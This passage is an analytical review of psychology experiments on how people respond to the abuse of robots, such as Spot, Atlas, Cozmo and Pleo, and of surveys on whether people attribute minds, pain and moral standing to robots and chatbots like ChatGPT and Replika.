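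The researchers cut each version into 16 clips. Fourteen showed abuse, from insults such as "You are completely useless!" to firing a handgun at the victim, and two showed the victim fighting back. The researchers recruited 166 people online and randomly assigned each to watch the human or the robot. They excluded 39 who had seen the footage before or found it unrealistic, which left 59 who saw the human and 68 who saw the robot. Participants rated the behaviour in each clip on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" (1) to "required" (7), with 2 meaning "unacceptable" and 3 meaning "frowned upon".

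Participants rated the acceptability of abusing the human at 2.40 on average and of abusing the robot at 2.53, a difference that was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that there is no difference, but any real gap is probably small. The reported figures are compatible with abuse of the robot being anywhere from 0.1 points less acceptable than abuse of the human to about 0.4 points more acceptable. When the excluded participants were included, the gap grew to 0.2 points and came closer to significance. The human version was also harder to believe, accounting for 23 of the 34 people whom the researchers removed for finding the clips unrealistic.

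In the clips where the victim fought back, participants rated the human's retaliation at 3.74 and the robot's identical movements at 2.99, because they saw the robot's response as more abusive. Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people think robots deserve the same protection from harm as humans but not the same right to defend themselves. They also argue that, since participants distinguished between human and robot here, the equal ratings for abuse were probably due to participants seeing the robot as humanlike.

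These ratings don't show that participants sympathized with the robot. Someone who thinks bullying is wrong whoever the victim is, and who finds a violent robot more alarming than a violent man, would give exactly these ratings without crediting the robot with any feelings. The experiment measured disapproval, not whether anyone felt sorry for the robot.

Bartneck had earlier found far less restraint among people who hurt the robot themselves. *Robot abuse – a limitation of the media equation* (Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues, 2005) repeated the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the victim. Milgram's participants were told to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and in the best-known version 26 of 40 gave the maximum shock. Every participant gave the maximum shock to the robot. In later experiments, Bartneck and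 his colleagues asked people to destroy small robots. Some did, although people treated a robot that seemed intelligent less harshly.

People can therefore judge abuse of a robot to be about as wrong as abuse of a human and still hurt the robot more readily. The viewers in the 2020 study judged strangers who tormented a victim for no good reason. The participants in the obedience studies were following a researcher's orders and could blame the researcher, so they probably didn't think of themselves as bullies. The thought of a human's pain might stop someone from shocking him even under orders, but most people don't believe that a robot feels pain. They may feel sympathy when they watch a robot being abused, but not enough to disobey an order to hurt one.

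Bartneck and Keijsers warn that the people who destroyed robots may have acted out of obedience rather than a desire to abuse them. The robots were also cheap and simple, so people might treat a more advanced one differently.

By contrast, participants in a Geneva workshop were reluctant to hurt robots. Kate Darling, who researches human–robot interaction, describes the workshop in *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* (2021). She and Hannes Gassert divided about 30 conference-goers into five groups and gave each group a Pleo, a robot dinosaur, to name, play with and dress up. After about 45 minutes they told the groups to hit the robots, and later produced a knife, a hammer and a hatchet. Everyone refused at first. One woman agreed to smash another group's Pleo to save her own, but stopped mid-swing. Another participant took out her robot's batteries to spare it the pain. A man took the hatchet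 to his group's Pleo only after the organisers threatened to destroy all five.

Darling says that the workshop "wasn't science", and it had no comparison group. Participants had an audience, and may have been reluctant to be the first to smash a toy that the group had just been cooing over. They had also had time to grow attached to their robots, although ten minutes of acquaintance had no effect in the Pleo experiment. Still, they refused direct requests to hurt the robots, whereas Bartneck's participants complied. Although they had accepted some social awkwardness to protect a robot, most of them said afterwards that giving robots legal protection from abuse would be ridiculous, so they stopped short of the fourth step.

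Darling also describes an informal test by the radio programme *Radiolab*, in which six children held three things upside down for as long as they felt comfortable. They put a live hamster back upright after about eight seconds and a Furby, a talking toy that says "Me scared!" when upside down, after about a minute. One child said the Furby was only a toy, "but still". They held a Barbie doll for around five minutes, until their arms got tired.

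### Whether witnesses step in

In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018) staged robot abuse in front of 48 bystanders at an American university. Each participant took turns at a memory task with a young man who was secretly working for the researchers, in front of Cozmo, a small toy robot. With the experimenter out of the room, the man took it out on Cozmo whenever he made a mistake, first by calling it things like "stupid toy" and later by shaking it and knocking it over.

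Of the 48 participants, 45 set Cozmo upright again, 38 in front of the man and seven after he had left. Twenty-seven said something to discourage the man, but nobody told him outright to stop. The most forceful remark the researchers report was "You probably shouldn't do that."

People may have been less sympathetic than these figures suggest, since picking up a toy takes only a second and little effort. When participants explained why they had helped, 18 answers mentioned feeling bad for the robot and 11 mentioned that the treatment didn't seem right. But 14 mentioned wanting the robot to work, nine not wanting it to break, and six liking things tidy. One participant wrote "I don't have robot repair money". Nineteen people who had set Cozmo upright said they hadn't intervened at all.

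Tan and colleagues also varied how Cozmo reacted to the abuse. It ignored the man, acted sad and then angry, or looked sad and shut down for 15 seconds. Participants reported more distress when it shut down than when it acted sad and then angry (5.71 compared with 4.46 on a seven-point scale), but they were no more likely to pick it up. Some participants found the angry noises annoying, so a robot that protests loudly might get less sympathy than one that goes quiet.

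In a Yale experiment, people intervened more often to stop the abuse of a robot when other robots looked sad about it, but they did not report more empathy for the victim or see the treatment as more abusive. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* describes how a participant and an undercover researcher built block structures with three Cozmo robots, and the researcher abused one of them whenever it made a mistake. The other two robots either did nothing or turned to the victim and looked sad. The Yale team suggests that participants may have felt empathy without realising it, or that robots which ignored the abuse made ignoring it seem normal. The undercover researcher also remarked aloud that the robots looked sad, which might have prompted participants to intervene.

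Some of those who didn't step in thought that the robots had no feelings or wouldn't break. Others were too shy or scared to confront the man, so their inaction doesn't show a lack of sympathy. In an early trial in which the robot knocked down a structure that the humans had built, one participant joined in the abuse.

Field studies have looked more at abusers than at witnesses. Tan and colleagues review research in public places which found that children may bully robots out of curiosity or because others are doing it, even when they believe the robots could feel pain or stress. Robots had little success talking children out of it, so researchers programmed them to move closer to nearby adults. IEEE Spectrum concludes that bystanders don't reliably protect robots, even when the robot begs for help. As a rough comparison, Tan and colleagues cite evidence that children step in spontaneously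 in only 20 to 25 per cent of cases when one child bullies another. Nearly all the participants in Tan's laboratory helped the robot, probably largely because it was small and within arm's reach and the abuser posed no threat to them.

Witnessing abuse can also make people behave worse. Taeshik Gong, a marketing professor at Hanyang University in South Korea, ran video-based experiments on how customers react when they see another customer mistreat a service robot. According to *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment* (2026), a Times Higher Education article sponsored by the university, some witnesses feel empathy and become more considerate, while others start to treat rudeness to the robot as normal and copy it. The reaction depends on how humanlike the robot is and on the witness's moral identity, meaning how important being moral is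 to their self-image. Robotics and Automation News (2025) adds that expressive eyes, an emotional voice or personable gestures make empathy more likely, while a purely mechanical appearance makes some observers more likely to copy the aggressor's hostility.

A campaign video of someone smashing a delivery robot might win a few sympathisers but also lead other viewers to copy the abuse. Gong recommends signs and recorded reminders that tell customers how to behave, neither of which shows the abuse.

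### Do participants guess what researchers want?

Participants who watch a person torture a toy dinosaur and then report their feelings can guess which answer the researcher expects, and they may give it to be helpful or to avoid seeming callous. Bartneck and Keijsers note that people rarely bully robots in a laboratory because they are self-conscious and want to make a good impression. In Tan's study, one participant began to suspect that the abuser was part of the research team, and ten of the explanations for helping Cozmo were about benefiting the experiment.

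Bodily arousal and brain activity are hard to fake, but measuring them shows only that something affected the viewer, not that the viewer felt sympathy. In Yang's experiment, viewers of the Unitree reported almost as much anger as viewers of Two-Foot. The software found hardly any anger in the Unitree viewers' faces, so either they exaggerated or the software missed it.

A more persuasive argument is that the results don't match what a wish to please would produce. Each of Yang's viewers saw only one robot and didn't know that others saw a different one. A desire to seem kind should therefore have raised reported anger by a similar amount for all three robots, but anger was more than a point lower for Spider. The Yale researchers expected sad-looking robots to increase empathy, but participants' answers didn't show this effect, and Darling's participants openly defied the organisers.

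The Pleo experiment is more open to the objection because everyone in it saw both the kind and the cruel video and could easily work out the comparison. Participants in any of these studies could also have reported more sympathy than they felt, out of politeness. The differences between robots are therefore more trustworthy than the amounts of sympathy people report, and a campaign can't use a laboratory average to work out how many members of the public would feel sorry for a robot.

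## Whether being hurt makes a robot seem to have a mind

Many of the viewers who pitied a battered robot were sure that it felt nothing. A campaign gets past the second step only if people who watch someone hurt a robot think it has more of a mind, or more moral standing, than people who see the same robot left alone do. Psychologists have a theory of why this might happen, and they have tested it with stories, pictures and real Boston Dynamics videos.

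### The harm-made mind

Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) argued in *The Harm-Made Mind* that people infer a mind from apparent harm, as well as judging harm by whether the victim can feel. A wrong seems to need a victim, so when people see what looks like a wrong, they attribute a mind to whatever was harmed. On this hypothesis, someone who sees an engineer kick Spot assumes that Spot felt it because the kick looks wrong to her. The researchers consider this inference an intuitive error.

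The hypothesis builds on the template of agent and patient. Psychologists call filling in a missing patient "dyadic completion". *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018) mentions the creator of Kellogg's cereal, who claimed that masturbation was wrong because it caused harm. People who make such claims may condemn the act first and invent the harm afterwards to justify themselves, or they may condemn it because they perceive harm. Schein and Gray defend the second explanation. If the first were true of robots, a viewer who said that Spot felt the kick might only be justifying her dislike of the engineer.

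Ward and his colleagues ran five experiments, including one about a "highly complex social robot" called George. Participants read that George's caretaker, Dr Richardson, either re-oiled George's circuits regularly or repeatedly stabbed his sensors with a scalpel because he envied George's creator. Those who read about the stabbing thought George more capable of feeling pain. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, victims of harm also seemed more capable of emotion, hunger, self-control and planning, even though being stabbed is no evidence that a robot can plan. Harm had the same effect on how participants saw a corpse and a patient in a vegetative state whose nurse deliberately unplugged his food supply.

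The fifth experiment had the opposite result. Participants who read that a boss had physically abused Sharon, an ordinary conscious woman, thought she was less able to feel pain than did participants who read that he had behaved normally. The researchers concluded that harm makes people see more of a mind in a victim only if they saw little or none before, and makes them see less if they already saw a full one. If that is right, footage of abuse could become less useful to campaigners as robots come to seem to have fuller minds.

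The story about George was an imperfect test of how people see ordinary robots. It described him as having surprising emotional capabilities, such as detecting and showing happiness, surprise and fear, so readers had a reason to think he had feelings before anyone stabbed him. They also had to imagine George and his injuries.

### A burned face

Pictures avoid the second problem. In *Avatars in pain* (2018), Aleksandra Swiderska and Dennis Küster used pictures of faces, some altered to look robotic, and found that visible injuries raised mind ratings. The effect was much smaller than in the George experiment. Perceived pain and the viewer's empathy both helped explain the effect.

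That experiment couldn't show whether viewers were responding to the injury or to the malice behind it. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, varied the two separately. Each of their 253 participants saw one computer-generated picture of a human or a robot with a neutral expression. A hand either pointed a taser at the character or offered it a flower, and in half of the pictures the character had a burn on the right side of its face. Participants rated the character's capacity to feel and its consciousness on a scale from 1 to 7.

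Characters with burns got higher mind ratings (p = .01, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred such experiments). The burn accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings, after allowing for the other factors, whereas being human or robotic accounted for 37 per cent. Much of the burn's effect came from a single comparison. When the hand held a flower, the burned human scored 5.37 for mind and the unburned one 4.05. The burned robot scored only 0.16 points higher than the unburned one with the flower and 0.28 higher with the taser. The burn's effect did not differ significantly between humans and robots, so the robot's true gain may have been as large as the human's, but the overall result doesn't establish that the robot gained anything.

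Viewers thought the human had more of a mind when burned, which also conflicts with the earlier study, where Sharon seemed to have less of one when harmed. Küster and Swiderska had expected viewers to see less of a mind in the burned human.

The characters got no higher mind ratings when a taser was pointed at them than when they were offered a flower, and the average was slightly higher with the flower. This seems to count against the theory that being wronged makes something seem to have a mind, although the theory can accommodate it because a kind act also has an agent who does it and a patient who receives it. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa, 2017) found that people who imagined helping a robot saw it as having more of a mind. Campaigners could therefore try showing someone helping a fallen robot up, which would not risk teaching viewers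 to abuse robots.

### Stabbing George again

The most thorough replication is by Marieke Wieringa, who also ran the experiments in which people shook a robot. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) used George again in two experiments, with 429 and 677 participants. The team registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a prediction.

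The first experiment reused the original text about Dr Richardson and his scalpel. In the second, Dr Richardson had created the robot, George, and harmed him out of boredom with the maintenance, so that George was clearly the target. In both experiments, half of the participants read that George could detect and show emotions, and the other half read that he had no emotional abilities.

Harm raised the perceived capacity for pain in both experiments, but it accounted for only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation. Whether George could show emotions accounted for 8 per cent in the first experiment and 14 per cent in the second. The researchers had expected harm to have a bigger effect when George could show emotions but found no good evidence that it did. The table compares the average ratings for George with those for the robot with the burned face, all on scales from 1 to 7.

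| Robot | Pain, unharmed | Pain, harmed | Mind, unharmed | Mind, harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Küster and Swiderska, taser | 2.19 | 2.77 | 2.00 | 2.28 |
| Küster and Swiderska, flower | 1.93 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.42 |
| Wieringa 1, emotional George | 2.61 | 2.95 | 3.82 | 3.76 |
| Wieringa 1, unemotional George | 1.84 | 2.09 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Wieringa 2, emotional George | 2.14 | 2.73 | 3.58 | 3.39 |
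| Wieringa 2, unemotional George | 1.34 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.17 |

Pain ratings rose in all six comparisons, by between 0.2 and 0.6 points, so the effect is unlikely to be a fluke. But every average stayed below 4, the midpoint of the scale. On the whole, participants who read about the stabbing still denied that George could feel pain, though a little less firmly.

Ratings of George's mind as a whole hardly changed, but Wieringa and colleagues argue that the harm had two opposite effects that cancelled out. The stabbing made George seem more capable of pain, and people who thought he could feel more pain also rated his other mental capacities higher. In their statistical model, this raised his mind rating by 0.13 points in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. But among people who gave the same rating for pain, those who had read about the stabbing rated his mind lower, by 0.18 points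 in the first experiment and 0.21 in the second. The researchers suggest that these readers may have been dehumanising George, denying him a mind to make the stabbing seem more acceptable, as many people do with animals they eat.

That second finding is much weaker than it looks, because the researchers randomly assigned who read about the stabbing but not who believed George felt pain. Suppose two readers both rate his pain at 3. One read only that somebody oils his circuits, so she probably thinks highly of robots' minds in general. The other read about the stabbing and may have given a lower rating without it. The first reader will tend to rate the rest of George's mind higher, even if nobody plays down his mind to excuse Dr Richardson. It is safer to conclude that harm made George seem slightly more capable of pain and made no measurable difference to how much of a mind he seemed to have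 overall.

The researchers also suggest that people may react to the harm automatically and then reason the reaction away. They cite evidence that people see fewer victims in seemingly harmless wrongdoing when they have time to think than when they must answer quickly. If this happens with robots, comments written right after watching a video would overstate what viewers believe the next day.

People who give a robot a higher rating for pain may still not say that it has a mind. Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, re-analysed six studies in which 967 people met or watched the same humanoid robot, rated 20 of its capacities and then answered yes or no to whether it had a mind. People who thought it more capable of feeling were more likely to say yes, and this link was moderately strong. The link was weak for sensing and acting, and not significant for social and moral judgement.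 For a campaign that wants people to see minds in robots, harm therefore affects the right kind of rating, but only slightly.

### Four clips from YouTube

Küster and colleagues used the videos that upset people, which none of these experiments did. Their study is the closest test so far of how viral clips affect viewers. They recruited 160 people online and showed each of them one real video, between 46 seconds and two minutes 41 seconds long. Two videos showed what Spot and the humanoid Atlas can do. Two others showed a person interfering with the same robots during a task, for example by hitting one with a hockey stick. The fifth showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner, which nobody harmed.

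The researchers expected the harmed robots to seem to have more of a mind than the unharmed ones, and the effect to be stronger for Atlas because it looks more human. They measured perceived pain, experience, agency and consciousness on a seven-point scale. Harm made no significant difference across the four measures together (F(4,122) = 0.62, p = .649). If harm had no effect, differences at least this large would still turn up about two times in three.

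Spot, the doglike robot, scored higher than the humanlike Atlas for experience (2.06 compared with 1.57), agency (3.76 and 3.09) and consciousness (3.45 and 2.72). Both scored very low for pain (1.75 and 1.50). Spot also seemed less conscious when somebody was harming it (p = .006), the opposite of the harm-made mind effect. The difference was not significant for Atlas.

Judgements of how people should treat the robots followed a different pattern. The researchers asked whether the robot deserved compassion, fairness and protection from harm. Viewers thought the harmed Atlas deserved better treatment than the unharmed Atlas (p = .002) and the harmed Spot (p = .006). Harm made no significant difference to how viewers thought Spot should be treated, although the treatment of Spot had caused the outcry in 2015.

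The 65 or so people who saw a robot being harmed also rated the human's behaviour from 1 ("definitely wrong") to 7 ("definitely right"). Ratings averaged 3.13 for harming Atlas and 3.91 for harming Spot. The average for Spot is almost exactly the midpoint, so the typical viewer wasn't outraged about that robot. The difference between the robots was barely significant (p = .048), and it narrowly missed significance after accounting for participants' gender.

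The Boston Dynamics videos did change attitudes towards AI in general. People who saw Spot or Atlas were more hopeful about AI than people who saw the Roomba (5.49 and 5.31, compared with 4.85, on a seven-point scale). They also associated robots with more discomfort. The paper reports no significant effect on concerns about AI overall, but the test statistic it prints would be significant, so one of the two is probably a misprint.

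On individual questions, viewers of the Boston Dynamics robots more strongly expected AI to bring joy through entertainment, enable new forms of transport and displace jobs. They were also more afraid of losing control of AI and of AI killing people in war, but these differences were not quite statistically significant. The researchers tested nine statements separately, so a few differences could easily be due to chance. Only those for entertainment and jobs would remain significant after a strict correction for this.

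These shifts aren't evidence of how abuse affects people's views, because the analysis combined the harmed and unharmed robots and compared them all with a vacuum cleaner. Seeing impressive robots may simply have made people expect more of AI. A video that Boston Dynamics made to show off a robot's balance could therefore make viewers more enthusiastic about the technology, even if they disapprove of the kicking.

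### Why the clips can't settle the matter

The harmed and unharmed clips differed in more than the harm. In the unharmed clip, Spot opened a door, which is surprisingly humanlike for a dog-shaped robot. In the harmed clip, a person got in its way. Spot may have seemed less conscious there because viewers saw it struggle, not because they saw someone hurt it. Küster and colleagues also think the door mattered, and they conclude that what a robot can do affects how much of a mind people attribute to it more than its appearance does. Because the study used only one clip for each combination of robot and treatment, it can't separate the effect of seeing Spot struggle from the effect of seeing it hurt.

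The harm-made mind effect may therefore have been hidden. Being harmed could have made Spot seem somewhat more conscious, while failing to open doors made it seem much less so. A fairer test would compare two versions of one video in which the robot did the same things, with a person hitting it in only one of them.

The study was also smaller than planned. Its authors wanted 43 people for each of the four Spot and Atlas videos. They recruited 160 people, but some watched the Roomba, and the reported statistics imply that about 129 saw the other four videos, or roughly 32 per video. A study of that size would probably detect a medium-sized effect, but by a rough calculation, it would detect an effect on perceived pain as small as the one in Wieringa's experiments only about a third of the time. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because harm may raise perceived pain a little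 and the video study may have been too small to detect the increase.

On the other hand, real clips have an advantage over George and the burned avatars. Boston Dynamics' employees hit the robots to test them, so the researchers didn't need a cover story and participants had fewer hints about which answer was wanted. Spot and Atlas are also plainly mechanical, unlike the whimpering toy dinosaur in earlier experiments. But viewers can excuse the person with the hockey stick because they can see it's a test, so footage of vandals might get a stronger reaction.

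The study also stops short of the fourth step, because it asked about compassion and protection but not about legal rights.

### Compassion without consciousness

If the result for Atlas holds up, people can become more protective of a robot without thinking that it has more of a mind. Campaigners could then skip the argument about whether robots feel anything, which they would probably lose, and show people how others mistreat robots.

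Küster and colleagues take the split as support for "relational ethics", an approach that the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel developed. Gunkel co-wrote the study. On the standard view, a being's moral standing depends on a property such as consciousness, so we have to find out whether it has that property before deciding how to treat it. The relational view instead bases moral standing on how we relate to the being. Koban and Banks mention anecdotes of soldiers holding funerals with full military honours for robots that served alongside them. The relational view can make sense of these funerals without assuming the soldiers believed the robots had felt anything.

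One argument for the relational view is that the standard view bases moral standing on inner states, which nobody can observe in another being. Another is that philosophers disagree about which property matters. Koban and Banks describe an earlier version of Coeckelbergh's position, in which appearing to have the relevant qualities is enough for moral standing. An objection to both versions is that a creature that really suffers, but that nobody knows or finds appealing, would seem to have no claim on anyone.

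The experiment shows how people assign moral standing, but they could be assigning it wrongly, so the results can't establish which of these philosophical views is correct. Even as a description of what people do, the relational account fits the data loosely. Viewers knew either robot only from a single clip, yet the harmed Atlas received more compassion than the harmed Spot. The obvious difference is Atlas's humanlike body, which is a property of the robot itself, though not a mental one.

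The split is also narrower than the overall ratings suggest. Spot seemed more conscious than Atlas overall, but nearly all of that difference came from the unharmed clips. When a person was harming them, the two robots seemed about equally conscious (p = .854). So viewers gave different amounts of compassion to two robots they thought about equally conscious, rather than more compassion to one they thought less conscious. These are also group averages. The viewers who saw more of a mind in Atlas may still have been the ones who wanted to protect it, but the paper doesn't report whether they were.

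*Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* (2022) discusses the habit of treating social robots as if they had feelings. This habit suggests that a viewer might also deny on a questionnaire that Atlas is conscious while reacting to it as if it were. Her compassion would then depend on perceiving a mind after all, even if she would not admit it.

Viewers may instead have been judging the person with the hockey stick. Someone who dislikes him may agree that Atlas deserves protection as a way of saying that he should stop. Viewers also felt more compassion for the robot whose treatment they thought more wrong. Wieringa and colleagues asked participants how helpful and caring Dr Richardson was in general. Harming George accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in these ratings in the first experiment and 22 per cent in the second, but only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in George's perceived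 pain. The researchers point out that the effect on Dr Richardson's ratings may reflect a general dislike of harmful acts. The gap suggests that stories of robot abuse affect people's views of the abuser much more than their views of the robot, though a man who stabs out of envy would be expected to seem unkind.

The pictures of the burned robot count against this explanation. Participants reported more empathy for burned characters than for unburned ones, and it made no difference whether the hand in the picture held a taser or a flower. The burned robot's empathy score was 3.10 with the taser and 3.28 with the flower. Participants evidently didn't need to see an attacker to empathize with the robot, at least when its injury was visible. But people can empathize with a robot without thinking it deserves protection, and the burn may have made the robot's face look more like flesh.

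An experiment could separate these explanations by showing Atlas knocked over by a person in one video and by a falling branch in another, with the same damage. If viewers were only expressing disapproval, the branch video shouldn't make Atlas seem more deserving of compassion. If it did, viewers would be responding to what happened to Atlas, and campaigners would have less reason to look for footage of people behaving badly.

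## Minds and moral concern attributed to chatbots

If viewers felt for Atlas because they saw it fall, footage of robots may not increase their concern for systems like ChatGPT, which have no body and only write or speak. These are the AI systems most people deal with. Surveys can show whether people judge robots and chatbots alike, but only an experiment can show whether changing people's views of one machine also changes their views of others.

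### Seeing a fall and reading a complaint

When someone kicks Spot, viewers see its legs scramble for balance, but they have to imagine any pain. A chatbot can write that it is hurt, afraid or lonely, but users see only the text. These words are weak evidence of feeling, as the parody about constipation suggested, and the same chatbot might tell the next user that it has no feelings at all.

Text alone can upset people. The critics of the "AI Torture Chamber" were reacting to a model's written account of its pain. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) cites a study in which users of Replika, a companion chatbot, felt guilty about causing its "death" when they deleted the app. Some also felt guilty that they couldn't give it enough emotional support.

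*AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes an earlier survey on what makes a chatbot's dialogue seem conscious. Emotional expression and reflection on its own thinking mattered more than apparent knowledge, but the same cue made a chatbot seem more conscious to some respondents and less conscious to others. A chatbot that writes about its suffering may therefore persuade some readers that it is conscious and make others suspect a trick.

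People with technical knowledge can also attribute minds to chatbots. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) describes a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient because it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. Google rejected the claim.

### How much people think ChatGPT can feel

In an early survey published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States about phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences that feel like something from the inside. A majority thought it was at least possible that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, have it. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, the more often people used such tools, the more consciousness they attributed to them. Using a chatbot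 may make it seem conscious, or people who already find it lifelike may use it more.

The majority who saw "some possibility" that ChatGPT is conscious includes people who think the chance is small as well as people who are sure of it. The researchers also concluded that lay people don't understand phenomenal consciousness the way a psychologist or neuroscientist would.

People are much less willing to attribute pleasure and pain to chatbots. In the survey of 26 entities by Ladak and colleagues, published in 2025, participants thought ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. This is consistent with the first survey, because a person can allow that ChatGPT might be conscious and still rate its capacity for pain close to zero. But campaigners would be misusing the first result if they quoted it as evidence that most people think chatbots can suffer.

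Participants in that survey only read a short description of ChatGPT, and talking to a chatbot might be more convincing. For *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited 46 people at places such as community fairs, shopping venues and a museum. Participants first rated how capable AI in general is of feeling, giving an average of 2.31 on a scale from 1 to 7. They then chatted for 15 minutes with Jackie, a character created in Replika for the study, and rated Jackie's capacity to feel at 2.29 on average. The ratings concern different things, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, but the conversation evidently didn't persuade most people that Jackie felt much.

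Ladak and colleagues mention contrary evidence from an earlier study, whose participants rated ChatGPT higher for both experience and agency after seeing its replies to three short prompts. Seeing a chatbot's output can therefore raise ratings, though perhaps not for people who already know what chatbots can do. Most of Banks and Li's participants used language models every week.

People may be especially prone to treating chatbots as if they had minds. According to a review cited in *The Embodied Hijack* (2026), people ascribe beliefs and goals most reliably to systems that produce language and respond to what the user writes, even while acknowledging that the systems have neither.

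### Robots and chatbots on the same map

Ladak and colleagues' survey is useful for the third step because the same people rated robots, chatbots and animals on the same 0-to-100 scales. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of the entities. To measure moral patiency, the researchers asked how wrong it would be to harm each entity and how much it deserved moral concern.

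The four AI systems rated highest for moral patiency all had bodies: Jennie, a robot puppy that responds to touch (35.9), followed by the humanoid Sophia, Spot and a self-driving Tesla. The chatbots ChatGPT, Replika and Wysa, a mental-health app, scored lower than these but higher than the voice assistants Alexa and Siri. Participants rated every AI system below an ant, the lowest-rated animal, and below a river, which they thought could hardly feel anything.

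However, having a body doesn't guarantee a high score. The Roomba, whose body is a disc rather than lifelike like Jennie's, scored 18.4, the lowest of the AI systems, including all three chatbots.

Perceived feeling also cannot explain why participants gave Spot and the Tesla, which have bodies, more moral patiency than ChatGPT, because they thought all three were about equally incapable of feeling. It explains only part of the difference between Jennie and the Roomba. Jennie's rating for experience was 12 points higher, which the researchers' estimates suggest is associated with a difference of only about five points in moral patiency. The actual difference in moral patiency was more than 17 points.

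One possible reason is that harm to a physical object is easier to picture. Anyone can imagine denting a Tesla, but it is less obvious what harming ChatGPT would involve. Respondents may also have been thinking of the owner's repair bill. After further analysis, the researchers consider this unlikely to explain their results, but they acknowledge that two questions can't fully separate concern for a machine from concern for its owner.

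### Which features raise concern

Comparing real machines can't isolate the effect of having a body, because the machines differ in too many other ways. Ladak, Harris and Anthis therefore used a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two options whose features vary randomly. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one raises the chance that people pick an option.

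The 1,163 participants, all living in the United States, each made 13 choices between two "artificial beings". A table described each being by seven of 11 features, and participants chose the one that it would be more morally wrong to harm. The researchers described behaviour instead of inner states ("expresses emotions", not "feels emotions"), because some people think that no machine could have feelings. These are the effects of the main features, compared with a being that lacked them:

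| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements to a great extent | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions to a great extent | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans to a great extent | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage to a great extent | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language to a great extent | 11.3 |
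| Acts autonomously to a great extent | 10.6 |
| Has a robot-like body | 6.6 |

A robot-like body therefore increased moral concern much less than expressing emotions, which a chatbot can do in writing. On these figures, an expressive and considerate chatbot could attract more concern than a silent robot. Ladak and colleagues' 2025 paper describes another survey with a similar implication. Digital copies of human brains and human-like robots were among the AIs that attracted the most moral concern.

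Yet Spot scored higher than the chatbots on the map, even though Replika's description mentioned emotional support and Spot's mentioned industrial inspections. The pictures may explain the difference. Participants in the conjoint experiment read the words "robot-like physical body" in a table, whereas those in the later survey saw a photograph of a four-legged robot. A written label probably understates the effect of a visible body, and a video of that body falling over might have an even larger effect.

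The conjoint results rank the beings but don't measure how much concern participants had for them. Participants had to choose one being from each pair, even if they thought harming either would be fine. They could also have imagined different harms for different beings, such as kicking a robot and deleting a program. The researchers checked this with 20 new participants, who typically understood "harm" broadly and gave reasons about the beings themselves. Almost half said they had picked beings with more humanlike features.

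Four of the five features with the strongest effects concern how well the machine treats people. The researchers suggest that people see AI as threatening and grant it the most moral concern only if it shows good intentions. If so, pleas for a chatbot's survival may not be the best way to win sympathy for it. An AI's attempts to avoid damage had only about half the effect of its acting on moral judgements, yet UFAIR's campaign concentrates on deletion.

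### Telling people that an assistant can feel

Participants in the conjoint experiment had to decide for themselves whether a machine that expressed emotions had any, but Pauketat and colleagues told their participants whether the machine had emotions. In their four experiments, first reported in a December 2025 preprint, participants read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information.

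The first experiment, with 254 people, varied Corion's autonomy. Half read seven statements, such as that Corion could turn itself on at any time, and a short story. In the story, a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, and Corion turned itself on, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. The other half read that Corion couldn't turn itself on and stayed off until someone needed a calculation.

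The second experiment, with 256 people, varied Corion's sentience. In the sentient version, Corion had "unlimited sensing capacities" and a wide range of moods, and the same breeze gave it intense pleasure. In the other version, it felt nothing. Everyone in both experiments then read about the same mild mistreatment, in which Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and told it to work overtime while its colleagues stopped.

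Participants first answered questions about Corion, on scales from 0 to 100. They then gave their views on robots and AIs in general, on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each description raised the average answer.

| Question | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Corion is autonomous (0–100) | 63 | 37 |
| Corion is sentient (0–100) | 30 | 63 |
| Corion has a mind (0–100) | 28 | 45 |
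| Robots and AIs deserve good treatment (1–7) | 0.6 | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Fairness applies to robots and AIs (1–7) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| AI may harm people (1–7) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advanced AI should be banned (1–7) | 0.2 (not significant) | 0.6 |

Describing Corion as sentient raised ratings of its mind by almost half the length of the rating scale, but raised support for treating robots and AIs well by only about a twentieth of the scale for that measure. Participants may have accepted that Corion could feel and reasonably concluded that this was little evidence about other machines. The moral questions also weren't about Corion, so the experiment didn't measure how much concern people felt for it.

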